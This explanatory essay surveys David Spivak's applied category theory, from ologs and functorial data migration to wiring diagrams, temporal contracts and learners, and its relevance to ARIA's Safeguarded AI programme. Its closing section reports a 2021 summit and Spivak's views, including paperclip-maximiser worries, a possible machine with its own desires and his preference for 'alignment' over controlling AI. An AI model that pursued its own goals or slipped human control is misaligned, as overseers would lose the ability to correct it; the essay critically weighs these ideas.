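# David Spivak and category theory as a foundation for safeguarded AI world models

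## Concepts and databases as categories, 2007 to 2019

David I. Spivak is an American mathematician who has worked since about 2010 on category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them, as a language for models in science and engineering. He began with databases. His work bears on which language people should use to write a model of the world if they want to check an AI system's designs against it. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a bet on the kind of language Spivak helped to develop, and it funds a team that includes him.

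Spivak took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007. His thesis was in pure geometry, on derived manifolds, which extend the usual family of smooth spaces so that the intersection of any two is a space of the same kind, even where they merely touch. He changed subject as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Oregon. In *Category Theory for Scientists (Old Version)*, Spivak (2013) recalls "naively knocking on doors" in the computer science department there until Paea LePendu taught him about databases. He then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For part of 2012 he spent ten minutes a day on the question "What is information?", and his notes are still on his website.

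Spivak was bothered by how experts store what they know. Doctors' offices fax handwritten notes to one another. Scientists draw careful connections between concepts, then publish them in journal articles, which Spivak describes as silos of English prose, with methods sections that almost nobody can follow well enough to repeat the experiment. He wanted a notation for the ideas themselves that a computer could store and a stranger could reuse.

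### Ologs

*Ologs* (Spivak and Kent, 2012) introduced a notation called the olog, short for "ontology log". An example Spivak used more than once has two main boxes, "an employee" and "a department". An arrow labelled "works in" runs from the employee box to the department box. Another, labelled "manager", runs from the employee box back to itself, because a manager is also an employee. Each arrow stands for a function, so every employee works in exactly one department and has exactly one manager.

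Two arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow. For example, "manager" followed by "works in" is an arrow from an employee to the department of that employee's manager. A category consists of objects (here the boxes) and arrows between them, with a rule for composing arrows that meet. Every object also has an arrow that does nothing, and a chain of three arrows gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is composed first.

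So far this is little more than a graph. The extra power comes from equations between paths. In this company a manager always works in the same department as the employee, so the author of the olog declares

manager, then works in = works in.

The equation also implies facts that no one has entered. Putting "manager" in front of both sides shows that the manager's manager must be in the manager's department, which is also the employee's. Not every pair of paths should be equated, however. *Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak, 2010) gives the example of a landline telephone, whose area code matches the region where the telephone is located. For a mobile phone, the two paths to "region" can give different answers, and only the person who designs the schema knows which situation holds.

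A functor is a translation from one category to another that preserves composition. Filling the olog with data is an example. One assigns a set to each box and a function to each arrow, in such a way that the declared equations hold, and this is a functor from the olog to the category of sets and functions. Spivak's sample data for the employee box, with names in place of his row numbers, come to this:

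| Employee | Works in | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | Sales | Turing |
| Turing | Sales | Turing |
| Russell | Production | Russell |

Hilbert and his manager, Turing, both work in Sales, as required by the olog's equation that employees work in the same department as their managers. If Hilbert's manager were instead Russell, who works in Production, the path through the manager would end at Production while the direct path would still end at Sales. The equation would fail, and the table would no longer count as data for this olog. A program can find this fault by following the arrows.

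Spivak and Kent acknowledge that ologs resemble ordinary concept maps, which also have boxes and labelled arrows. In a concept map, an arrow labelled "has" can join a father to his children. An olog cannot include that arrow, because each of its arrows must be a function, which gives exactly one output for each input, and a father may have several children. This restriction is inconvenient for authors, but it means that any olog can be converted mechanically into a database schema (a database's tables, columns and rules), and that a functor between two people's ologs specifies exactly which concept in one corresponds to which concept in the other. The restriction also exposes diagrams that only look meaningful. The cover of Spivak's 2013 draft textbook shows the scientific method as a loop in which a prediction leads to an experiment, but he points out that this arrow is not a function, because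 the same expert might design different experiments for the same prediction on different days. The arrow makes sense only once the expert and the time are fixed.

The rules for ologs keep them structurally sound but do not ensure that an olog "correctly reflects reality", as Spivak and Kent warn near the start of their paper. They give the example of an olog that assigns a man and a woman to every marriage. A reader who knows of marriages between two men will think it wrong, which Spivak and Kent treat as a discrepancy between world-views. Another of their examples, about mothers, shows that the rules can detect inconsistent data but not data that are consistently wrong. If the data give Eve as Cain's mother, and also as the woman in the pair of his parents, the two paths agree. If one "Eve" is changed to "Steve", a check fails, but if every "Eve" is changed, all the checks pass again. Anyone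 who hopes to verify an AI system against a model of this sort can therefore check consistency, but needs separate evidence that the model fits the world.

### Moving data between schemas

Two organisations seldom lay out their data in the same way, and moving records from one layout to another is tedious and error-prone. In his 2010 paper, Spivak approaches this problem with functors. A schema is a category in which tables are objects, columns are arrows, and rules are equations between paths. The contents of the database are a functor from that category to sets. A translation F from a schema C to a schema D is also a functor, which sends each table of C to a table of D and each column to a column or chain of columns. F alone determines three ways of moving data: Delta carries it backwards, from D to C, while Sigma and Pi carry it forwards, from C to D.

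In the smallest interesting case, schema C has two unrelated tables, A and B, and schema D has a single table, T. The translation F sends both A and B to T.

- Delta starts from data in T, say five rows. To fill A it looks up where F sends A, which is T, and copies T's rows. It does the same for B. Both tables end up with the same five rows.
- Sigma starts from data in A and B, say three rows and two rows. It puts them side by side in T, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 rows.
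- Pi starts from the same three rows and two rows and fills T with every pair made of one row from A and one from B, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 rows.

Sigma gives a union and Pi a set of pairs because they are the left and right adjoints of Delta. In so small a case, counting shows what this means. Take any table T with five rows. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to map Sigma's five rows into T. Delta makes two copies of T, and there are also 5³ × 5² = 3,125 ways to map A into one copy and B into the other. The two kinds of choice match one for one. For Pi the maps go in the other direction. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 ways to map T's five rows into the six pairs, and 3⁵ × 2⁵ = 7,776 ways to map one copy of T into A and the other into B. Such a match must hold for every possible T, so once the programmer chooses F, Sigma and Pi are completely fixed except for the names of the rows.

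In Spivak's example with columns, one table lists three people with their social security numbers and another lists four people with their salaries. Both include first and last names, and both map to a single table that has all the columns. Pi keeps only the pairs that agree on the names, which database programmers call a join, and returns two rows, for Sue Smith and Alice Jones. Sigma returns all seven rows. Where a salary is missing, it inserts a placeholder, such as "T1-001.Salary", that somebody can later equate with a real value. Sue Smith appears twice in Sigma's result because nothing in the schemas declares the two records to be the same person. Pi would pair the records even if they belonged to two different people called Sue Smith. The remedy is to state more in the schema. *Algebraic Data Integration (2015)* gives an example in which data about amphibians move into a schema about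 animals, where a constraint ensures that each amphibian counts as one animal.

Brendan Fong and Spivak give another example in their textbook, *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018). They take six emails, each with a sender and a receiver, and map the whole schema to a schema with one table and no columns. Sigma then returns the two groups of people whom the emails connect. Pi returns the one email that a person sent to themselves, from Bob to Bob.

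The migrations are canonical, but they can still lose information. If one table has three rows and another has two, applying Sigma and then Delta produces two tables with five rows each. Spivak notes that migrating data to the other schema and back restores the original data, whichever schema they start in, only when F is an equivalence of categories, which means roughly that the two schemas can hold the same information.

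Fong and Spivak trace this view of databases to several authors in the mid-1990s and credit Robert Rosebrugh and his collaborators with developing it much further. Most of that earlier work used sketches, which are categories with extra structure. Sketches can express more, but translations between them do not always come with all three migrations, Delta, Sigma and Pi. Spivak gave up that extra expressive power to keep all three. In *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (2012), he and the computer scientist Ryan Wisnesky write that Rosebrugh's group had found Sigma and Pi without identifying Delta as their adjoint, and had not built a query language on them.

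### CQL and Conexus

Wisnesky and Spivak built FQL, the Functorial Query Language. *Functorial Data Migration: From Theory to Practice* (Wisnesky, Spivak and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a supply-chain problem from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A manufacturing database records that a certain machine can drill holes in metal, and a separate source records that iron is a metal. The task is to combine the two so that a search for machines that can drill iron finds this one. The program was about 2,000 lines long, 1,800 of which defined schemas and data. A query about stainless steel returned two rows before the database was enriched in this way and many more afterwards.

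The team acknowledged that the example proved little, since every migration in it could have been written in SQL, the standard database language, though at greater length. FQL came with other examples that SQL cannot express, but those were smaller. Category theory gave a clear account of what a query means, but the convenience came largely from SQL. The team found that they could often write a query in SQL's "select, from, where" style when they "had no idea" how to write it using Sigma, Pi and Delta, and that such queries ran faster. They concluded that any functorial language should have that style built in.

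By 2017 the language was called AQL and Wisnesky had a company, Categorical Informatics, to sell it. *AQL Data Modeling* (2017), a conference slide deck, offers applied category theorists the slogan that work nobody will pay for is "just a hobby". The language is now called CQL and the company Conexus, and Spivak lists himself, Wisnesky and Eric Daimler as its co-founders. Conexus (2022) reports that it spun out of MIT in 2015 and was funded first by US government small-business research grants and later by venture capital and revenue, with clients in energy, banking and government.

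CQL contains an automated theorem prover. According to Conexus' *Categorical Databases*, a CQL program cannot produce data that violate a declared integrity constraint, and the software catches such errors at compile time, before any data move. This is a small working example of the machine checking against a formal model that Safeguarded AI seeks on a larger scale. Conexus' claim to guarantee "the correctness of CQL programs" is too strong if it is taken to cover undeclared constraints. The open-source version processes data only in the memory of a single machine and does not store or update a database.

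Conexus' best-documented customer is Uber, where each city had been free to build its own systems. Conexus' *Uber Data Consolidation* counts more than 260,000 tables in one storage system and describes a common model that translates schemas between over a dozen data technologies. It reports that Uber's analysts could then find and combine data across cities more easily. Joshua Shinavier of Uber endorses the approach on the same page, but the page is a vendor's account of its own success. It does not measure hours saved or errors avoided, or compare the approach with a conventional tool. In *Categorical Databases*, a talk given at Uber in April, Spivak (2019) presented data integration as one case of a broader need for "a shared fabric" between disciplines that describe the world in different terms.

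### Queries as diagrams

In 2018 Fong and Spivak published two papers on the mathematics of drawing database queries as wiring diagrams, which show boxes with ports joined by wires inside a larger box.

Fong and Spivak's *Hypergraph Categories* (2018) studies hypergraph categories, in which wires can split, merge, start and stop freely, as in an electrical circuit. Mathematicians had rediscovered this structure at least five times, for uses as different as automata and quantum systems. The usual definition builds a picture piece by piece from primitive parts. Many different constructions give the same picture, so the definition must also specify when two constructions are equivalent. Spivak, who had come to the structure through databases, instead recorded the connections directly, by listing the ports of the inner boxes and the outer box and stating which junction each port attaches to.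 The paper proves that the two approaches describe essentially the same thing.

Fong and Spivak (2018), in *Graphical Regular Logic*, then use such pictures for reasoning. Regular logic is the part of ordinary logic that has only "equals", "true", "and" and "there exists". Suppose one wants every pair of an employee x and a person z such that z is the secretary of x's department. The formula is

∃y. WorksIn(x, y) ∧ Secretary(y, z).

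In the diagram, WorksIn and Secretary are two boxes inside a larger one. Placing them together means "and". A wire joins them at y, and because it doesn't reach the outer edge, it means "there exists". The wires for x and z reach the edge, so x and z make up the answer. One draws inferences by editing the diagram. For example, one may erase a box because "P and Q" implies "P".

Database researchers know these formulas as conjunctive queries, which are among the most common kinds of query. One formula implies another when every answer to the first query is also an answer to the second, and Chandra and Merlin proved in 1977 that a computer can always decide whether this holds. Fong and Spivak's main theorem is that the diagrams lose no information, because one can rebuild the regular category (the kind of category whose internal logic this is) from the formulas in each context and the implications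 between them. However, the formulas cannot use "or", "not" or "for all". Adding rows to a database never removes an answer to such a query. The logic also cannot express a prohibition such as "no employee is their own manager", so a language for stating what an AI system must never do would need a more expressive logic.

### A model of mathematical models

In *Categories as Mathematical Models*, written for philosophers, Spivak (2014) makes the general claim that underlies the particular constructions, that category theory is "a mathematical model of mathematical models". He argues from three postulates, which he illustrates with a submarine's sonar. The first is that modelling something means foregrounding certain observable aspects of it and formalising them together with their relationships, as sonar does with the distances and angles of nearby objects. The second is that a model is valuable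 to the extent that it helps its user deal with the subject, as the sonar screen helps the pilot steer. The third is that one knows a model only through its relationships with other models.

Category theory formalises the last postulate. It describes an object only by the arrows into and out of it, yet much can still be expressed this way. A vector in a space V, for instance, corresponds to the linear map from the real line to V that sends 1 to that vector. Doubling the vector means composing that map with the map that doubles the line. Yoneda's lemma, a basic theorem of the subject, shows that in general the arrows into an object determine it, up to a relabelling that makes no substantive difference. On this view, the employee box of an olog gets its meaning entirely from its arrows, its equations and its translations into other ologs.

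Spivak shows in the same paper that a discrete dynamical system, a set of states with a rule for which state comes next, is a functor from the natural numbers to the category of sets. This description is correct and neat, but it predicts nothing about any actual system that the rule did not already predict. More generally, we seem to learn nothing in particular about algebra, logic, physics or company payrolls from a language that fits them all equally well. Spivak raises this objection himself, quoting a line he attributes to Karl Popper: "A theory that explains everything, explains nothing."

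Spivak replies that category theory is, in the topologist Jack Morava's phrase, "a theory of theories of anything", rather than a theory of everything. It leaves each discipline to solve its own problems, but offers conceptual clarity and a way to carry knowledge from one field to another wherever someone can construct a functor between them. In this reply he concedes the critic's main point, since the predictions still have to come from the discipline. His case therefore depends on whether category theory provides that clarity and transfer in practice. Spivak postulates that the value of category theory is the help it gives its users, but he says that his paper does not attempt to prove that it helps them.

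The database work is the best evidence from this period that category theory does more than rename existing ideas. A translation between schemas yields the operations Sigma and Pi, which act as unions and joins, even though nobody wrote the translation with those in mind. A theorem prover can also reject a faulty migration before it runs. Both gains are limited to organising and checking what people have already written down, and the supply-chain trial, where SQL would have been enough, suggests that they can be slight on ordinary problems. Spivak ends the paper by asking who decides that a given category adequately models a given subject, a question his formalism does not address.

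Spivak made the case for category theory to working scientists in *Category Theory for the Sciences* (MIT Press, 2014), which grew out of a course he taught at MIT in the spring of 2013. The book requires no mathematics beyond linear algebra. In the free draft, Spivak admits that he is "not a scientist" and asks his students to help find out how category theory might be useful in their own fields. He already had some scientific collaborators, including the MIT materials scientist Markus Buehler, with whom he used ologs to draw an analogy between the structure of spider silk and that of music.

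The mathematician Nick Scoville, reviewing *Category Theory for the Sciences* for the Mathematical Association of America, called it "a gem that will endure" (Scoville, 2015). He observed that computer scientists had largely failed to notice even the established uses of category theory for data structures, and wrote only that "time will tell" whether scientists would begin to use categories and functors in their work. A lay reader, luxon, was less persuaded. In a review on the social reading site BookWyrm, luxon had wanted help with thinking clearly and found the book heavy on mathematics, often unnecessarily, and poor at explaining why it was proving what it proved. One anonymous reader is weak evidence, though Spivak hoped to win over readers of this kind. Stöger (2021), reviewing *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*, the published version of *Seven Sketches*, for a crystallography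 journal, recalled that mathematicians used to call category theory "abstract nonsense", only half in jest.

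## Composing systems that act, change and learn, 2013 to 2024

Spivak's database work describes records that do not change on their own. From 2013 he and several co-authors applied similar mathematics to systems that do, such as tanks of brine, aircraft and neural networks. Throughout, they asked what one can compute about a whole system from its parts and the way they fit together.

### Wiring diagrams

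The outer box of a wiring diagram has ports of its own, so it can be a part in another diagram. In *The operad of wiring diagrams*, Spivak (2013) showed that wiring diagrams nested this way form an operad, an algebraic structure for combining many parts into a whole and such wholes into larger ones. His main examples were mathematical relations, database queries and circuits.

Vagner, Spivak and Lerman (2014), in *Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams*, used the boxes in wiring diagrams to represent open dynamical systems. An open dynamical system has a hidden state and two functions. The update function takes the current state and input and gives the state's rate of change, or the next state in a version that runs in steps. The output function takes only the state and gives the system's observable output.

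Suppose a plant with state s receives an input a from outside and an input b from a controller, and the controller, with state t, receives the plant's output c. Joining them in a loop means substituting each output function into the other's update function:

rate of change of s = F(s, a, b(t))
rate of change of t = G(t, c(s))

The result is another open dynamical system, with the pair (s, t) as its state and a as its only input. Outputs depend only on states, so one can read both outputs before computing either update, and the loop is therefore not circular.

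Vagner and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook exercise about two tanks of salt water that feed each other through pipes. Tank 1 holds 30 gallons and sends 3 gallons a minute to tank 2, so it loses a tenth of its salt each minute. Tank 2 holds 20 gallons and sends 1.5 gallons a minute back. Both also receive brine from outside. With Q₁ and Q₂ for the ounces of salt in each tank, the joined system is

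Q₁′ = −0.1 Q₁ + 0.075 Q₂ + 1.5
Q₂′ = 0.1 Q₁ − 0.2 Q₂ + 3

and it settles at 42 and 36 ounces. A student would normally write these equations down in one go. The wiring diagram separates what is true of each tank from what is true of the pipes, so that one can replace a tank without rederiving everything else.

Suppose the two tanks form one unit in a factory that has a third tank. One can derive the unit's equations and then attach the third tank, or ignore the unit's boundary and connect all three tanks at once. Vagner and colleagues prove that both methods give the same system, however deeply units are nested. They must forbid wires that run straight through a box from input to output, because a feedback loop around such a box could leave a wire joined to itself with no system on it.

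So the equations of the whole follow from the equations of the parts. Safety does not follow in the same way. Take a device whose state obeys x′ = −x + u, where u is its input, and whose output is 2x. Left alone, x dies away to zero. If the input stays between −1 and 1, and x starts in that range, x stays there too. Most engineers would call this device well behaved. But if two of them feed each other, the equations become

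x′ = −x + 2y
y′ = −y + 2x

If x and y start equal, they stay equal and each grows at a rate equal to its own size. After five units of time they are about 148 times their starting size, and they never stop growing. Each device doubles a steady signal, so a trip round the loop quadruples it. If each device halved the signal instead, the loop would be stable.

The composition rule gives the right equations for this example, even though the system they describe blows up. The steady states of coupled systems can also be worked out from their parts. Yau (2015), in *Operads of Wiring Diagrams*, cites a paper in which Spivak shows that these states compose by matrix arithmetic. Here the only steady state is x = y = 0, but knowing this does not show that the machine is safe, because even the smallest equal push to both devices sends them away from that state.

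### Contracts over time

One response is to state what each part is guaranteed to do, then prove that these guarantees together imply the desired behavior of the whole system. Schultz and Spivak (2017) built a logic for such proofs in *Temporal Type Theory*.

Schultz and Spivak begin with a behaviour type, which gives, for every length of time, the set of things that can happen over a window of that length. With the clips of a film, for example, one can always cut a long clip to a shorter one. One can often also glue two clips that agree where they overlap into a longer clip, but Schultz and Spivak do not require this, because some useful properties would be lost if they did. One such property is that an altitude may wobble but is never lower than it was five or more seconds earlier. Every flight path passes this test over any four-second window, since no two moments in the window are five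 seconds apart. If gluing were automatic, two acceptable four-second windows that overlap by two seconds would make an acceptable six-second one, and by repetition every flight path of any length would pass.

Their remedy is to treat closed intervals, rather than instants, as the points of time. An instant is then an interval of length zero. The windows from 0 to 4 and from 2 to 6 no longer cover the window from 0 to 6, because neither contains the interval from 1 to 5. They also treat windows that differ only in their starting date as the same, reasoning that an experiment should work as well tomorrow as today.

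Behaviour types form a topos, a kind of category with an internal logic. Each statement in this logic has a collection of windows over which it holds, rather than being simply true or false. If it holds over a window, it also holds over every shorter window inside. For example, "If the alarm sounds, the pump stops ten seconds later" counts as true over any window shorter than ten seconds, because a window that short cannot contain a counterexample. Unlike the logic of Fong and Spivak's query diagrams, this one has "not" and "for all", so it can express a prohibition. But no algorithm can settle every statement in it, and Schultz and Spivak call it "wildly undecidable".

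A contract is a statement about the signals at a component's ports. A system satisfies an outer contract if the contracts of its components, taken together, imply it whatever values the hidden signals take. Schultz and Spivak test this on a problem they learned from researchers at Honeywell during a NASA project: keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The real arrangement involves radar, pilots and a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns a pilot of nearby aircraft and suggests a manoeuvre. Their model is much smaller. It has one aircraft, which must get safely clear of the ground, and four contracts:

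- The altitude is never negative, and the safety margin is greater than zero.
- The TCAS signals "climb" while the altitude is below the safe altitude plus the margin, and "level" while it is above.
- The pilot passes each signal on unchanged after a fixed delay.
- The aircraft climbs at a fixed rate on "climb" and holds its altitude on "level".

The conclusion is that once the delay and the time needed to climb to the safe altitude have passed, the aircraft is always at or above that altitude. If the safe altitude is 1,000 feet, the climb rate is 20 feet a second and the delay is 5 seconds, the aircraft is at or above 1,000 feet at all times after 55 seconds.

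The proof relies on the altitude never falling, since no command lowers it. At 50 seconds, the time a full climb takes, the aircraft is either already above 1,000 feet, and stays there, or below 1,000 feet plus the margin. In the second case it has been below that level all along, so the TCAS has been signalling "climb" for the whole 50 seconds. The pilot relays this signal from second 5 to second 55, and the aircraft gains 1,000 feet.

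This proves a property of a whole from properties of its parts, and it combines a continuous motion, a discrete signal and a delay in a single argument, as Schultz and Spivak set out to do. But the contracts are assumptions that nobody derived from an actual TCAS or pilot, and they leave out descent, other traffic and disobedience. Schultz and Spivak also wrote the proof by hand. They mention that the proof-checking programs Coq and Lean could validate reasoning in their logic, but they did not run the case study through either.

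The logic does not supply the key implication, either. Someone has to find contracts strong enough to yield the conclusion and prove that they do. For the two devices that feed each other, the natural contract is "if the input stays within 1, the output stays within 2". Both devices satisfy it, but nothing about the loop follows from it, because an output of 2 violates the condition on the other device's input.

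### Learning as composition

A neural network is also made of parts, and those parts change as it trains. In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) asked when a learning algorithm for functions from A to B and another for functions from B to C combine into a learning algorithm for functions from A to C.

The obvious attempt fails. The combined algorithm receives examples that pair an input in A with a desired output in C. The part that maps A to B needs a desired output in B, and nobody has provided one. Fong and colleagues therefore include a way to produce it in the definition. A learner from A to B consists of a set of parameters and three functions:

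- *implement* takes a parameter and an input and gives an output;
- *update* takes a parameter, an input and a desired output and gives a new parameter;
- *request* takes the same three things and gives an input that the learner would have preferred, which serves as the desired output for whatever part comes before it.

Suppose a network has two parts, f and g, with one weight each. f multiplies its input by 2, and g multiplies f's output by 3. The training example has input 1 and target 5, the error is half the squared difference between the network's output and the target, and the step size is 0.1.

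| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| f's output | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| g's output | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| g's new weight | 3 − 0.1 × (6 − 5) × 2 | 2.8 |
| g's request to f | 2 − (6 − 5) × 3 | −1 |
| f's new weight | 2 − 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) × 1 | 1.7 |

Ordinary backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, treats the network as one function and differentiates the error with respect to each weight. For f's weight the derivative is (6 − 5) × 3 × 1 = 3, so the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7, as in the table. The network now gives 2.8 × 1.7 = 4.76 on the same input, which is much closer to 5.

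The theorem is that this agreement always holds if the step size is fixed and positive and the error e(x, y) is a differentiable function of the prediction x and target y that meets one further condition. For each prediction, every possible slope of the error in x must come from exactly one target. Gradient descent, which moves each parameter a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, is then a functor from differentiable functions with parameters to learners. This means that joining the functions and then training the whole gives the same updates as turning each function into a learner and then joining the learners. The same holds for parts placed side by side.

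The condition on slopes is necessary for the request because f trains correctly only if g passes back a target that gives f's error the right slope. In the example, that slope is 3. With squared error, the slope is the prediction minus the target, so the target must be 2 − 3 = −1. Fong and colleagues interpret a request as a corrected input that would have reduced the error, but it is better understood as a gradient in the form of a training example. Here, g turns −1 into −3, which is further from the desired output of 5 than the original output of 6 was.

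Cross-entropy, an error function widely used for classification, does not meet the condition because its slope is undefined when the prediction is exactly 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues show that the requests still make sense if predictions stay strictly between 0 and 1. In other respects the theorem is more general than practice needs. It applies to any division of a network into sub-networks, not only into layers, and to differentiable parts that do not resemble neurons, while the definition of a learner does not involve derivatives.

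The theorem describes how a network is trained but does not guarantee what it learns. Fong and colleagues hope that an update brings the output closer to the target, but they do not require it, and they note that a learner need not converge on the right function however many examples it sees. A learner whose update function ignores the data and leaves the parameter unchanged satisfies the definition and composes with other learners as well as a useful one does.

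### Interfaces and wiring that change

The boxes considered so far always accept the same kinds of input, but many real things do not. *Poly* (Spivak, 2020) and the textbook *Polynomial Functors* (Niu and Spivak, 2023) use polynomials to describe interfaces that vary. Each term stands for one output that the system can show, and the exponent of y in that term is the number of inputs the system can receive while showing that output.

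The polynomial y² + y can represent an eye. The term y² is the open eye, which receives one of two signals, light or dark. The term y is the closed eye, which has only one possible input and so receives no information. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022), which uses the same mathematics, describes an eye that perceives only when its lid is open. In y² + 1, the closed eye has no possible input, not even the passing of time, so nothing can cause it to reopen. Niu and Spivak's own example is a stopwatch, y + 2y². At zero it has only a start button. While running it has "lap" and "stop" buttons, and once stopped it has "start" and "reset".

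The polynomial also describes how such a system can change state. If the eye has a set S of internal states, then S² + S contains every option available to it in a given state. It can show "open" and have a next state for each of the two signals, or show "closed" and have a single next state. A dynamical system with this interface assigns one of these options to each state. Systems are wired together using maps between polynomials, which carry outputs forward and inputs backward. The earlier wiring diagrams are a special case in which the available inputs and the wires never change. Niu and Spivak report that at least twelve of the 59 talks at the 2022 conference on applied category theory used these polynomials or close relatives.

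*Learners' Languages* (Spivak, 2021) shows that learners are dynamical systems of this sort. A learner's state is its parameter, its input is a training example, and its output is the whole function it currently implements, together with its rule for making requests. In the worked example above, f starts in state 2, where it outputs the function "multiply by 2", and moves to state 1.7 when it receives the example (1, −1). The people Spivak thanks for conversations include David A. Dalrymple, who later directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

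The systems with a given interface form a topos, so they too come with a logic. Its statements are about the tree of everything a learner would do under every possible sequence of examples. A proposition is a set of these trees that contains, along with any tree, every tree reached from it by following a branch. This suits statements that begin with "whenever". One can state that a learner follows gradient descent, by specifying which functions it may show and how each example takes it from one to the next. One can also limit what it may ever learn. "The error will at some point fall below 1 per cent" is not a proposition in this sense, because a learner whose error has already fallen that low may never reach that level again.

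It is possible to state a limit that does not hold, such as that f's weight is never negative. The tree includes every example that anyone could supply, and with the same step size, a single example with input 1 and target −30 takes the weight from 2 to −1.2. A weaker statement does hold. If the weight is not negative, and the next example has an input between 0 and 3 and a target of at least 0, the new weight is not negative either. As with the aircraft, the guarantee depends on an assumption about the surroundings, here the training data. For one weight, the check takes a line of algebra. Spivak offers no method for carrying out such checks on a network of realistic size, and his list of future work begins with a richer language for writing the propositions.

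Polynomial interfaces already allow the wiring between systems to change with the systems' internal states. *Learners' Languages* also defines a more general kind of connection, which has its own state that determines how the parts are wired at each moment. Spivak compares it to an officer who watches what the employees produce and how the world responds, and then reorganises them. Brandon Shapiro and Spivak develop the idea in *Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* (2022), where the wiring changes with what flows through it, though their definition does not require the new wiring to be better than the old. One of their examples is deep learning, where the weights determine how strongly each unit of a network affects the next, and every training example changes the weights. Another is a prediction market, which pools its participants' forecasts and gives more influence to those whose past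 forecasts did well. Such organisations can be nested inside larger ones, like boxes in a wiring diagram, and one can compute how the larger organisation will rewire itself.

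## The Topos Institute and Spivak's views on AI, 2018 to 2026

While working on this mathematics, Spivak also helped turn applied category theory into a field with its own textbooks, courses and conferences. He and Fong taught from *Seven Sketches* at MIT, which put the course materials online. His list of *Talks* includes workshops on applied category theory at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in spring 2018, and conferences on it from 2019. In 2019 he also gave a general lecture on the subject at ETH Zurich, the investment firm Bridgewater and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

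He and Fong founded the Topos Institute, a nonprofit that Spivak describes as "dedicated to bringing structural mathematics to the world". He spoke at its colloquium in February 2021 and is now a senior scientist and fellow there. In 2021 the institute's stated purpose was to develop mathematical sciences of "connection and integration" and so steer humanity towards a better future. More recently, it has described its aim as shaping technology for public benefit. Spivak traces his motive to 2007, when he read *The Moment of Complexity*, which he credits with foreseeing fake news. In *All my relations* (2024), a talk at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), he said he had spent the 17 years since asking how category theory could help humanity "make better collective sense".

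### The 2021 summit

In May 2021 Topos brought category theorists and AI safety researchers together at an online summit. Spivak organised it with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021), they held it because many safety researchers wanted better abstractions for intelligence, agency and optimisation, and category theorists had tools for building them. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker at the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave $50,000.

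The summit had six three-hour sessions over three weeks. The safety researchers came from MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Future of Humanity Institute and Pactum AI, a company that automates contract negotiations. To prepare, participants could watch David Dalrymple and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, discuss the main worries in AI safety and where category theory might help.

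Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist, attended as the official recorder. In *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary*, he writes that a safety researcher would often pose a problem and someone else, usually a category theorist, would question the concept it relied on. For example, the category theorists responded to talk of controlling AI by asking whether a thermostat controls the temperature of a room or the temperature controls the thermostat. After hearing warnings about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, they asked whether a large corporation maximising its profits was already such a machine. Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but understood why their questions frustrated people working on urgent problems. In most of the conversations he heard, the category theorists did not go on to offer tools for those problems.

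Hirsh thought such tools were possible. Russell's paradox showed that not every definition can describe a set, and mathematicians responded by specifying which constructions are allowed. He hoped they could treat "truth" and "control" in the same way. His best example is Garrabrant's work on causation. The standard theory, due to Judea Pearl, takes a list of variables as given. Garrabrant made the division of the world into variables part of the mathematics, and recovered much of Pearl's theory along with some finer results. Taking a concept apart can therefore be useful, but Garrabrant, who did it in this case, is a safety researcher.

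### Utility, control and elegance

In his own talk at the summit, *Cultivating Strategies* (2021), Spivak criticized the idea of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. A rational agent is supposed to choose the action with the highest expected number, and many arguments about dangerous AI start from such an agent. Spivak objects that a utility function must be defined on a space of possibilities, and the theory does not explain where that space comes from. People are not born with one. An infant does not blink when someone throws a ping-pong ball at its face, and it has to learn that walls are hard. The possibilities an adult can weigh develop through dealings with parents, village and world. Spivak wants to understand that development before anyone assigns numbers to the possibilities.

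Spivak sketches an explanation that begins with the origin of life. Living things find ways to release energy that would otherwise stay locked up, and they keep the ones that work, which he calls strategies. Genes hold some strategies, and people learn others. An agent is then something like the continuing work of collecting and improving strategies, and utility is the agent's understanding of what is good for it. He acknowledges that he cannot yet say what drives the process.

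He then observes that databases, grammar checkers and recommender systems are already part of human activity, and concludes that collective intelligence is emerging rather than one superintelligent machine. He allows that a machine with its own desires may also appear. He thinks collective intelligence can be dangerous too, because it can concentrate greed and fear, as money does, and people could wipe themselves out by inventing a new virus.

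Spivak wants to "align with that which creates us both" rather than control AI. He sees hope that "elegant" AGI, if it came first, would outcompete AI built for control. He is willing to let the human form go and keep consciousness, and he expects people's best contributions to suit an AI that aims to cultivate the best strategies.

The point about utility identifies something that the usual theory leaves out, but it does not make a goal-directed machine any less dangerous. A chess program chooses among moves that its programmers defined, and it wins whether or not anyone can explain how people come to see possibilities. The examples behind the claim about collective intelligence show how widely AI had already spread, but they do not rule out a single dominant system later.

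Spivak's own account of life weakens the case for alignment with "that which creates us both". He says in the same talk that genes and strategies "don't care so much about the individual agents" and that the wider ecosystem of experiments is what persists. If that process made both people and AI, aligning with it gives people no particular protection. As for elegance, Spivak values abstractions that hold a lot of structure with little content. A system built on them might well be cheaper or more capable than its rivals, but he gives no reason to expect that it would win, or that it would treat people well if it did. He mostly words these last steps of the argument as hopes.

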